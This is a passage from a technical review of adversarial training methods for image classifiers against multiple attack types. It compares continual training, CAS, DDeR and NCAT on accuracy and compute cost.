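Training on the newest attack alone fails mainly because StAdv and l∞ conflict. The StAdv update cut l∞ accuracy from 28.4% to 6.1%. The l∞ update then cut StAdv accuracy from 54.5% to 11.2%, and the ReColor update lowered it to 3.9%. Accuracy under l2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5% during the StAdv update but returned to 70.5% during the l∞ update, which used no l2 attacks. How much a network forgets therefore depends on which attack it trains on next. Longer updates on the newest attack make the forgetting worse.

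The drop between the first two columns has another cause besides forgetting. Union accuracy includes l∞ once it is among the known attacks, and few networks classify much more than 40% of images correctly under it. MAX trained from scratch, which has no earlier training to forget, also drops by 16 points.

Including old attacks is easy in this setting because the defender still has the training images and the code for every known attack, whereas some kinds of continual learning have no access to data from earlier tasks. The main drawback is computation. Each new attack slows updates with MAX, but it doesn't slow updates with error-proportional sampling.

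### A penalty on moving the outputs

Dai and colleagues also add a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's raw class scores, the numbers that it turns into probabilities:

loss = attack loss + λ × the average over images of [ max over δ of the distance between scores(x + δ) and scores(x) ]

The penalty uses Euclidean distance, approximates the maximum with a single attack step, and sets λ to 0.5 during fine-tuning. It comes from a bound on the gap between a network's losses under two attacks. If neither attack can move the scores far from their clean values, the two losses must be close, so robustness to one attack should carry over to the other. Using the penalty in both the initial training and the updates raised the final union accuracy of error-proportional sampling from 29.4% to 34.9%, and its clean accuracy from 86.6% to 87.6%.

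Most of the benefit came from initial training, before the first update. Initial training on l2 with the penalty, at λ = 1, gave 48.2% accuracy under StAdv, compared with 2.1% without it. Union accuracy over all four attacks was already 31.3% with the penalty, higher than the network trained without it reached after three updates. Updating the network trained with the penalty added only 3.6 points.

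The StAdv figures may be too high because Dai and colleagues used only 20-step gradient attacks for StAdv and ReColor, whereas they measured Lp accuracy with the full AutoAttack. A penalty that keeps the scores stable could also make the gradient less useful to an attacker, so weak attacks might miss adversarial examples. At least part of the improvement is real, since the penalty also raised the initial network's l∞ accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.4% to 34.0%.

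To separate the two stages, they added the penalty only during fine-tuning, for 144 pairs of an initial and a new attack on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Union accuracy over the pair usually rose, by up to 8.7 points for a network trained on StAdv and then fine-tuned on the kaleidoscope attack. Clean accuracy usually fell, and when the new attack was l∞, robustness to the initial attack generally fell too.

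A version of the penalty that takes less compute replaces the attacked image with a randomly noisy one. For an l∞-trained network on CIFAR-10, using uniform noise during initial training raised union accuracy over 12 attacks from 1.3% to 8.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.5% to 78.0% and l∞ accuracy from 51.0% to 40.6%. During fine-tuning, the noise version lowered union accuracy for many of the pairs.

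### Other datasets and another order

On CIFAR-10, the continually trained network with the penalty averages 58.9% accuracy over the four attacks, compared with at most 54.5% for the networks trained from scratch. MAX trained from scratch has higher union accuracy, 37.4% against 34.9%, but took more than twice as many hours to train.

The comparison is less favourable on other datasets. Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, where they used a ResNet-18. They also tried a second order, with l∞ first, then StAdv, ReColor and l2. The table gives the final union accuracy over all four attacks, with ten epochs per update.

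| Data | First attack | Newest only | Error-proportional | Error-proportional, with penalty | MAX | MAX from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 2.5 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| | l∞ | 15.8 | 37.2 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| | l∞ | 9.9 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| ImageNette | l2 | 22.6 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
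| | l∞ | 50.3 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 55.3 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch with MAX beats every kind of continual training. The largest gap, almost 13 points, is on ImageNette when continual training starts with l2. The penalty helps on ImageNette, but on CIFAR-100 it lowers union accuracy when training starts with l2 and makes almost no difference when it starts with l∞.

Starting with l∞ gives a better result for every fine-tuning method on every dataset. This agrees with Croce and Hein's finding that l∞ is the best starting norm on CIFAR-10. However, changing the order also changes the last attack, which matters when each update uses only the newest one. With l∞ first, continual training with MAX on CIFAR-10 beats MAX from scratch by four points. Dai and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

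The updates add little on ImageNette when l∞ comes first. Before fine-tuning, the l∞ network already has 50.3% union accuracy over the four attacks. Three updates with error-proportional sampling raise this to 50.6%, and MAX raises it to 54.2%. With the penalty, union accuracy falls from 52.9% before the updates to 52.0% after them.

Longer updates don't close the gap to training from scratch. With 25 epochs per update and starting from l2, MAX rises from 41.4% to 44.8% on ImageNette and error-proportional sampling from 36.3% to 40.7%, but both remain more than ten points below training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, MAX barely changes, and error-proportional sampling falls from 10.6% to 8.4%. On this evidence, the safest choice is to start from l∞ and use MAX while the list of attacks is short enough for it to be practical.

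### How 11 attacks affect one another

Wang and colleagues, who developed CAS, worked with 21 attacks: three Lp attacks (l1, l2 and l∞), 17 others such as snow, fog, blur and wood grain, and one perceptual attack. To see how training on one attack changes robustness to the others, they first fine-tuned an l∞-robust CIFAR-10 PreAct ResNet-18 on single attacks for three epochs each and recorded how its accuracy changed under every attack. In the resulting matrix, rows are training attacks and columns are test attacks.

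They report that the entries sum to −0.355, so single-attack fine-tuning destroyed more robustness than it created. A more detailed matrix in their appendix covers 11 attacks, and its entries add up to −1.578, or an average of −1.3 percentage points per entry. Dividing its row totals by 11 gives the average effect of training on each attack:

| Fine-tuned on | Average change over 11 attacks, in points |
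| --- | --- |
| Gabor noise | +6.5 |
| l1 | +5.3 |
| l∞ | +2.8 |
| l2 | +1.8 |
| Elastic stretching | −0.3 |
| Blur | −0.5 |
| Fog | −2.0 |
| Snow | −3.4 |
| Pixelation | −4.6 |
| JPEG compression | −9.0 |
| Wood grain | −10.8 |

The effects are asymmetric. Training on Lp attacks improved robustness to most non-Lp attacks, but training on most non-Lp attacks lowered Lp robustness. Training on l∞ improved robustness to l2, but training on l2 lowered robustness to l∞. Training on snow lowered robustness to elastic stretching much more than training on elastic stretching lowered robustness to snow. Training on pixelation lowered robustness even to pixelation, which Wang and colleagues attribute to unstable early training that more epochs might fix.

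These asymmetries may partly come from the order of the runs. Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as sequential, which suggests that each run started from the previous run's network. Gabor noise came directly after snow in the matrix, so some of the benefit of Gabor training could be recovery from damage done by snow training. Fine-tuning the same starting network separately on each attack would settle this.

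### How far the weights can safely move

Wang and colleagues explain the losses by the distance that the weights travel during fine-tuning. Suppose a network has trained on attack p and now trains on attack q. Let R be the average of its expected losses under the two attacks, g the gradient of R with respect to the weights, and ψ the angle between g and the gradient of the loss under q alone. R does not increase as long as the weights move by less than

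2 × |g| × cos ψ / λ_max

where λ_max is the largest curvature of R at the starting weights, and ψ is less than 90 degrees. If |g| is 1, cos ψ is 0.5 and λ_max is 10, the limit is 0.1. Moving in q's direction lowers R at first, because the two gradients partly agree, but the curvature term grows with the square of the distance and eventually outweighs the gain. A strong conflict between the attacks makes cos ψ small, which shrinks the safe distance.

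The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth near the starting weights, that the worst perturbation for each image is unique and changes smoothly with the weights, and that λ_max is positive. It also treats the entire second training phase as one small, straight step against q's gradient and ignores higher-order terms. Three epochs of fine-tuning are unlikely to amount to such a step. Staying within the limit is sufficient but not necessary, so a larger change in the weights may also be safe. Wang and colleagues describe how to estimate the three quantities for a real network but give no values, and the constant learning rate in their runs allows large changes in the weights.

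The bound is best read as a reason to switch attacks often, because training on one attack for many consecutive batches can move the weights far in one direction, and frequent switching repeatedly moves them back.

### Choosing attacks with a bandit algorithm

CAS switches attacks at every batch and tries to learn which ones are worth running. It treats this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines: a player chooses repeatedly among machines with unknown payouts and has to balance playing the best one so far against trying the others. For every batch, CAS does the following:

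1. **Own progress.** For each attack, take the losses from the most recent batches that used it and fit a straight line to their logarithms. The steeper the line falls, the higher the reward. With logarithms, a fall from 2.0 to 1.0 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.2.
2. **Side effects.** For every other attack, compare the losses on its last two batches, and share the credit or blame among the attacks that ran in between, according to how often each one ran.
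3. **Score.** Add the two rewards to get R, then compute score = exp(α × R) + sqrt(2 × ln N / n). N is the number of batches so far and n the number that used this attack. The square root is a bonus for attacks that CAS has rarely tried.
4. **Draw.** Multiply each score by a weight that reflects the attack's importance, and draw one attack with probability proportional to the result.
5. **Train.** Run the attack and update the network on a loss that is eight ninths attacked images and one ninth clean ones.

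Suppose the loss under snow was 1.2 on its second-to-last batch and 1.0 on its last, with three l∞ batches and one fog batch in between. The logarithm of 1.2 / 1.0 is 0.18, which is divided by number of batches, so l∞ is credited with 0.14 and fog with 0.05. This credit is rough, because the fog batch may have caused the whole drop, or the last batch of snow images may have been easier.

The exploration bonus is on the same scale as the first part of the score, which is 1 when the reward is zero. After 1,000 batches, an attack that has run ten times gets a bonus of 1.18, and one that has run 100 times gets 0.37. CAS draws attacks at random, so even an attack with a low score gets some batches, whereas a standard bandit algorithm of this type would always pick the attack with the highest score.

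Wang and colleagues set α to 10, so an attack's own progress probably has little influence. For an attack of weight 1 whose log loss falls by 0.1 over 100 batches, the slope is 0.001, which multiplies the first part of the score by only 1.01. The side effects should matter more, because CAS adds them up over 20 other attacks. Removing them lowers average robust accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 on SVHN. Removing the exploration bonus lowers it by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

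### Results and cost with 21 attacks

The CIFAR-10 experiments start from an l∞-robust PreAct ResNet-18, and the CIFAR-100 and SVHN experiments from l2-robust ones. Each method fine-tunes for ten epochs. "Fixed order" cycles through the attacks in the same sequence. PCGrad computes the gradients for all 21 attacks on every batch and uses projection to resolve conflicts between the gradients. Robust accuracy is a weighted average over the attacks, and time is the average over the three datasets.

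| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting network | 82.9 | 33.5 | 48.0 | 16.6 | 80.4 | 40.2 | |
| Fixed order | 82.9 | 51.2 | 56.9 | 27.1 | 92.8 | 53.0 | 40 min |
| SAT | 84.6 | 51.4 | 57.9 | 27.5 | 93.3 | 55.9 | 40 min |
| E-AT | 83.6 | 51.5 | 57.4 | 27.6 | 92.1 | 56.3 | 40 min |
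| CAS | 85.3 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 28.0 | 93.9 | 57.8 | 40 min |
| AVG | 84.6 | 51.5 | 57.8 | 27.4 | 93.0 | 56.3 | 13.1 h |
| PCGrad | 84.4 | 52.1 | 57.9 | 28.1 | 93.2 | 57.6 | 13.3 h |

Every method improves greatly on the starting network, and the ones that need little compute get most of the improvement. CAS has the best clean accuracy on all three datasets, and its robust accuracy is always within 0.3 points of the best. It takes about a twentieth of PCGrad's time because it runs one attack per batch instead of 21. Its bookkeeping adds only about 20 seconds to the 40 minutes SAT takes.

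CAS has a clear lead over SAT in robust accuracy only on SVHN, where it is 1.9 points ahead. Its leads on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are about equally small. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy is 0.9 points lower than SAT's on the Lp attacks and 1.7 points higher on the others.

The appendix includes a test on MultiRobustBench, a public benchmark that compares defences across many attacks and attack strengths. On a PreAct ResNet-18, CAS scored 51.9 and E-AT scored 52.2, using nearly the same amount of computation. On a WideResNet-28-10, CAS scored 2.5 points below MNG-AC, a method that trains on several attacks from the start, but used less than a tenth of the computation.

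The averages also depend on how much weight each attack gets. On CIFAR-10, each Lp attack has a weight of 6 and each of the other 18 attacks has a weight of 1, so the two groups have equal total weight. Raising the Lp weight from 1 to 12 increases the network's average accuracy on Lp attacks from 50.4% to 53.2% and lowers its average on the others from 53.0% to 49.2%. On SVHN, snow, fog and blur get the larger weight instead, because the images are street photos.

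None of these results is a union accuracy, which could be much lower with 21 attacks. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength of each non-Lp attack until the starting CIFAR-10 network withstood most of them on 20% to 60% of images. This keeps any one attack from dominating the average, but also removes the extreme cases that would limit union accuracy.

Training on more attacks seems worthwhile if the goal is average robustness. Adding the non-Lp attacks to CAS three at a time steadily raised the overall average, though it slightly lowered Lp accuracy. Some additions also reduced robustness to attacks added earlier. For example, training on edge, fog and texture attacks reduced robustness to wood grain, elastic stretching and pixelation.

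### Adding parameters for each attack

All these methods store every kind of robustness in the same weights, so training on one attack can overwrite robustness learned from another. Expert routing gives each attack some parameters of its own. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) freezes the weights of a CLIP model and adds a set of experts, which are small trainable corrections to the frozen layers. It also adds one router per attack, which sets how the experts are mixed. A separate network selects the router for each incoming image.

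The method, DDeR, has to train this selecting network without images from old attacks, so it stores the mean and covariance of the image features for each earlier attack and uses them to generate artificial features. The routers stay separate, but the experts are shared, so forgetting is still possible. To limit forgetting, DDeR averages the most active experts' old and new weights after each update.

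DDeR trains about 58,000 parameters, while competing methods train at least 82 million. After training on l∞, l2 and l1 attacks in turn on ImageNet, it had 58.3%, 42.8% and 38.2% accuracy against them, 1.3 to 1.6 points above the best competitor. It also did better on five attacks it had not trained on. Against snow, for example, its accuracy was 48.3% and the best competitor's was 39.3%.

These results are weak evidence about new threat models. In two of the three main attack sequences, the "new" attacks are mostly different algorithms for finding small perturbations, such as PGD followed by AutoAttack, so they resemble each other more than l∞ resembles StAdv. The reported union accuracy equals the l1 accuracy for every method. A true union would match only if every image the model classifies correctly under the l1 attack were also classified correctly under the other two, so the reported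 figure looks more like the lowest of the three accuracies. The l1 and l2 radii are the CIFAR-10 values of 12 and 0.5, far smaller than those Croce and Hein use on ImageNet.

The paper also reports no attack aimed at the choice of router, like the one that Zhang and Wang used against Robust CurveMoE.

Continual robust training and CAS also assume that the defender can run each new attack as often as needed. After a real incident, the defender may have only a few attacked images. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by training on a few examples of each new attack and generating artificial features to stand in for the old ones. It reports higher clean and robust accuracy than earlier continual methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

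## How much computation does fine-tuning save?

Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 with E-AT takes eight minutes on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours for training it from scratch with the same method. The eight minutes don't include training the robust network that fine-tuning starts from. A developer who doesn't already have one needs 3.5 hours in total, so fine-tuning saves almost no time.

### The budget for a ResNet-18

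Croce and Hein timed each method on CIFAR-10 using one Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU. The last two columns show their times per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs in their fine-tuning and full training runs.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Fine-tuning, 3 epochs | From scratch, 80 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l∞ only | 151 | | 3.4 h |
| E-AT | 160 | 8 min | 3.6 h |
| SAT | 161 | 8 min | 3.6 h |
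| MSD | 306 | 15 min | 6.8 h |
| MAX | 466 | 23 min | 10.4 h |
| AVG | 479 | 24 min | 10.6 h |

Fine-tuning is about 27 times faster for every method because it takes three epochs instead of 80. The saving is smaller for the WideResNet-28-10, which Croce and Hein trained from scratch for only 30 epochs, so three epochs of E-AT take a tenth of the time, 46 minutes instead of 7.7 hours. They also tried two learning rates for fine-tuning and kept the better one, and doing the same doubles the fine-tuning time.

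In the next table, each fine-tuning time includes the 3.4 hours of l∞ training. The RAMP times are estimates based on Jiang and Singh's finding that a RAMP epoch takes twice as long as an E-AT epoch on this network.

| Training | Total time | Union accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| l∞, then 3 epochs of E-AT | 3.5 h | 42.2 |
| E-AT from scratch | 3.6 h | 42.4 |
| l∞, then 15 epochs of E-AT | 4.0 h | 43.2 |
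| l∞, then 15 epochs of RAMP | about 4.7 h | 44.9 |
| RAMP from scratch | about 7.2 h | 44.6 |
| MAX from scratch | 10.4 h | 44.0 |

Training on l∞ first and then fine-tuning with E-AT saves almost no time over training with E-AT from scratch, because an E-AT epoch takes about as long as an l∞ epoch. RAMP and MAX run several attacks on every image, so doing most of the training on l∞ alone shortens the total. With RAMP, l∞ training plus fine-tuning takes about a third less time than training from scratch and gives similar union accuracy.

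Croce and Hein point out that fifteen epochs of E-AT fine-tuning are much faster than training with MAX from scratch, even including the time to train the starting model (4.0 hours against 10.4). But most of that gap comes from using E-AT instead of MAX, since E-AT from scratch takes only 3.6 hours.

A developer can also fine-tune copies of one starting network for several threat models. Training three separate ResNet-18s, one for l1 attacks, one for l2 attacks and one for all three norms (l1, l2 and l∞), takes 11.3 hours. Training one l∞ network and fine-tuning three copies takes 3.8 hours, including 25 minutes of fine-tuning.

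For unusual radii, preparing for fine-tuning can take longer than the training that fine-tuning avoids. Training the three specialists for RAMP's choice of norms takes about 11 hours, longer than training with MAX from scratch.

### Large networks and ImageNet

Public robust models matter most for large networks, which few developers could train themselves. In Croce and Hein's experiments, an epoch of adversarial training on the WideResNet-70-16 took about 6,100 seconds with the standard CIFAR-10 images and over 10,000 seconds with extra images, which double the number of updates. At the slower speed, three epochs take more than eight hours, and 80 epochs would take more than nine days.

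On ImageNet, one epoch took about 6 hours with l∞ or l2 attacks, 20 hours with l1 attacks and 13.5 hours with E-AT. The l1 attack is slow mainly because it uses 15 steps instead of five. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update needs one more pair, so l1 training uses 16 pairs instead of six, which would take 16 hours. The remaining four hours probably come from ranking the pixel values and projecting the perturbation back into the l1 ball. On CIFAR-10, where all the attacks use ten steps, an l1 epoch still takes 29% longer than an l∞ epoch.

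E-AT is therefore no longer as fast as SAT on ImageNet. SAT uses l1 for only a third of its batches, so its epoch should take about 10.7 hours. E-AT beats SAT by about two points in union accuracy but uses about a quarter more computation.

The slow l1 attack also means that fine-tuning saves time on ImageNet even if the developer has to train the starting model. At these speeds, 100 epochs would take 25 days with l∞ attacks and 56 days with E-AT. Training on l∞ and adding one epoch of E-AT would take less than 26 days. (The 100 epochs are only an example, though Yan and colleagues used that many.)

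Jiang and Singh timed E-AT, RAMP and MAX on a single A100, a newer GPU. Times are in seconds per epoch, and an asterisk marks runs that used extra training images.

| Data | Network | E-AT | RAMP | MAX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 78 | 157 | 219 |
| | ResNet-50 | 188 | 388 | 510 |
| | WideResNet-34-20 | 1,094 | 2,264 | 2,986 |
| | WideResNet-70-16* | 3,486 | 7,258 | 10,330 |
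| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 15,656 | 35,038 | 41,689 |
| | XCiT-S | 38,003 | 81,279 | 101,646 |

Three epochs on the WideResNet-70-16 take 2.9 hours with E-AT, 6.0 with RAMP and 8.6 with MAX. One ImageNet epoch on XCiT-S takes 10.6, 22.6 and 28.2 hours, respectively. RAMP takes about twice as long as E-AT throughout. It takes 24% to 30% less time than MAX on these CIFAR-10 networks but only 16% to 20% less on ImageNet, where the l2 attack it omits is one of the fast ones.

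### Does RAMP still win at equal compute?

RAMP's published leads over E-AT come from runs with equal numbers of epochs, which gives RAMP twice the computation. E-AT could train for twice as many epochs in the same time. Jiang and Singh don't compare the two methods at equal training time, but their timings and the longer ResNet-18 runs allow a rough comparison. Each row pairs a RAMP run with the E-AT run closest to it in training time.

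| RAMP epochs | Minutes | Clean | Union | E-AT epochs | Minutes | Clean | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 81.5 | 42.9 | 7 | 9 | 83.1 | 42.6 |
| 5 | 13 | 81.7 | 43.6 | 10 | 13 | 84.0 | 42.8 |
| 7 | 18 | 82.1 | 43.8 | 15 | 20 | 84.6 | 43.2 |

With about eight minutes of training, the two methods tie. E-AT's five-epoch run reaches 43.1% in less time than three epochs of RAMP take. With more time, RAMP leads by 0.6 to 0.8 points, but that lead is about the size of E-AT's usual variation between runs, and RAMP's clean accuracy is more than two points lower. The comparison may slightly favour E-AT, because Croce and Hein kept the best checkpoint of each run while Jiang and Singh kept the last.

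RAMP's advantage is clearer in longer runs. Fifteen epochs of RAMP take 39 minutes and reach 44.9% union accuracy. E-AT could run for 30 epochs in that time. Nobody seems to have tested this, but E-AT probably wouldn't catch up, because its union accuracy hardly changes between five and fifteen epochs.

MAX does no better than E-AT in the same amount of time. Three epochs of MAX take almost as long as nine of E-AT and reach 42.2%, while E-AT reaches 42.6% after seven epochs and 42.8% after ten.

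The evidence for larger networks is only indirect. Extending E-AT fine-tuning from one epoch to three raised union accuracy by 0.6 points on both a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and an l2-robust ImageNet ResNet-50. In the reruns, RAMP led E-AT by 1.7 points on the WideResNet-70-16 and 5.7 on XCiT-S, so doubling E-AT's epochs would probably close only part of these gaps. The comparison is less clear on the ImageNet ResNet-50, where RAMP scores below Croce and Hein's original one-epoch E-AT result.

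### One update or many

A defender who learns of new attacks over time must spend computation on every update. Dai and colleagues timed the updates in their CIFAR-10 experiment with four successive attacks, starting from l2. Times are in hours. "Random sampling" draws one of the four attacks for each batch, as SAT does with norms.

| Training | First model | Three updates | Total | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
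| Continual, error-proportional | 8.7 | 7.0 | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| Continual, error-proportional, with penalty | 17.2 | 9.7 | 26.9 | 34.9 |
| Continual, MAX | 8.7 | 18.1 | 26.8 | 36.0 |
| From scratch, random sampling | | | 13.2 | 30.8 |
| From scratch, AVG | | | 51.6 | 30.4 |
| From scratch, MAX | | | 61.1 | 37.4 |

Dai and colleagues correctly describe continual training with their penalty as much more efficient than MAX or AVG from scratch. Random sampling from scratch takes half as long as their method, but its union accuracy is about four points lower. It is also faster than continual training without the penalty and has higher union accuracy. So if the defender knows all four attacks at the outset, training in stages saves no computation compared with random sampling.

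The times for training from scratch are somewhat too low, because Dai and colleagues count them only up to the epoch with the best result, but count all ten epochs of every update. A defender has to train past the best epoch to know that it was the best. At the speed of the last updates, the full 100 epochs would take roughly 23 hours with random sampling and 85 with MAX. The 8.7 hours for the first model may also be too low, because ten epochs of l∞ training took 1.6 hours, so a hundred would take almost 16.

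Suppose the attacks appear one at a time, and the defender retrains from scratch with random sampling after each one. If each run takes the same 13.2 hours, the total including the first model is about 48 hours, three times as much as continual training with error-proportional sampling. Each update with continual training takes 2.3 to 2.4 hours instead of 13.2, so the deployed model is exposed to the new attack for less time.

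The penalty adds 8.5 hours to training the first model but only 0.6 to 1.1 hours to each update. Most of the added time therefore comes before any new attack appears, when time matters less.

Continual training with MAX takes the same total time as the version with the penalty and ends with slightly higher union accuracy. But its updates take 4.0 hours with two known attacks, 5.6 with three and 8.5 with four. This is about two hours per attack, so an update with ten would take around 20 hours. Updates with error-proportional sampling would take about as long as they do now, unless the new attacks are unusually slow.

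### Training from scratch with one attack step

Another way to save computation is to use fewer attack steps. *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models* (Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi, 2022) introduces NCAT, a method that trains a network from scratch against several norms with one attack step per batch instead of the usual ten.

Single-step training often fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but remains defenceless against longer ones. Sriramanan and colleagues saw this with l1 attacks. Ordinary single-step training ended with 0.0% robust accuracy, and NuAT, a more stable method designed for l∞, ended with 1.2%. Combining NuAT with a gradual increase in the radius raised this to 55.5% in a version of NCAT trained on l1 alone. The version for several norms works as follows:

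1. Start with a radius of zero and increase it steadily, reaching full size for the last ten epochs.
2. Alternate between l1 and l∞ batches, and take one attack step on each.
3. Train on the loss for the clean images plus a penalty on how far the attack moves the network's class scores.
4. Keep a running average of the weights, and use this average as the finished network.

The penalty in step 3 resembles the one that Dai and colleagues later used, but it is computed over a whole batch. The score changes of all the images form one matrix, and the penalty uses that matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For changes of a given total size, this sum is larger when they point in different directions. The attack searches for perturbations that raise the same quantity, which makes the perturbations within a batch more varied.

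On a ResNet-18, NCAT averaged 42.5% union accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. A stronger penalty raised this to 43.7%, close to the 44.0% of MAX, but lowered clean accuracy to 77.5%. A variant that attacks every batch under all three norms, using one step per norm, reached a lower union accuracy of 40.4%.

Sriramanan and colleagues give the cost in attack steps rather than hours, so the table below counts forward and backward passes over the whole run. In each epoch, NCAT needs about three forward-backward pairs per image, one for the attack and two for the weight update, because its loss uses both the clean and the attacked image. Training with a ten-step attack needs 11 pairs.

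| Training | Pairs of passes per image | Union accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E-AT, 3 epochs, robust network available | 33 | 42.2 |
| NCAT, 100 epochs from scratch | about 300 | 42.5 |
| E-AT, 80 epochs from scratch | 880 | 42.4 |
| l∞ for 80 epochs, then E-AT for 3 | 913 | 42.2 |
| MAX, 80 epochs from scratch | 2,480 | 44.0 |

When there is no robust network to start from, NCAT reaches the same union accuracy as E-AT with about a third of the computation, which would take roughly 1.2 hours on Croce and Hein's V100. Fine-tuning an existing robust network still needs about a ninth as many passes as NCAT.

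The saving over MSD is smaller than the NCAT paper suggests. The paper lists MSD with 50 attack steps, but the accuracy it reports for MSD comes from Croce and Hein's version, which uses ten. It also describes E-AT as fine-tuning but quotes E-AT's results from training from scratch.

NCAT does less well on a larger network. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 44.6% after 50 epochs of NCAT, compared with 46.4% for E-AT and 47.4% for MAX after 30. On ImageNet-100, a ResNet-18 trained with NCAT reached 41.5%. Sriramanan and colleagues report no run on the full ImageNet, where the savings would be largest, and they do not use their one-step attack to fine-tune a robust network. Three epochs of such fine-tuning would need only about nine pairs of passes per image, but would leave little time to raise the radius gradually.

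No single-step successor that handles several norms seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and recent work covers one norm at a time. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using 1.42 times as much computation as the simplest single-step training. When the same recipe used the standard attack step instead of the paper's new one, one run in three suffered catastrophic overfitting. NuAT, the method behind NCAT, scores 50.1% in the same AutoAttack comparison, so it is still among the best.

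Single-step training is harder still for sparse attacks, which limit the number of changed pixels but not the size of each change. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that the gap between the gradients from one-step and many-step attacks was about 100,000 times larger for sparse attacks than for l1, l2 or l∞ attacks, even when the sparse attack changed just one pixel. A one-step sparse attack is therefore a much poorer substitute for a many-step one.
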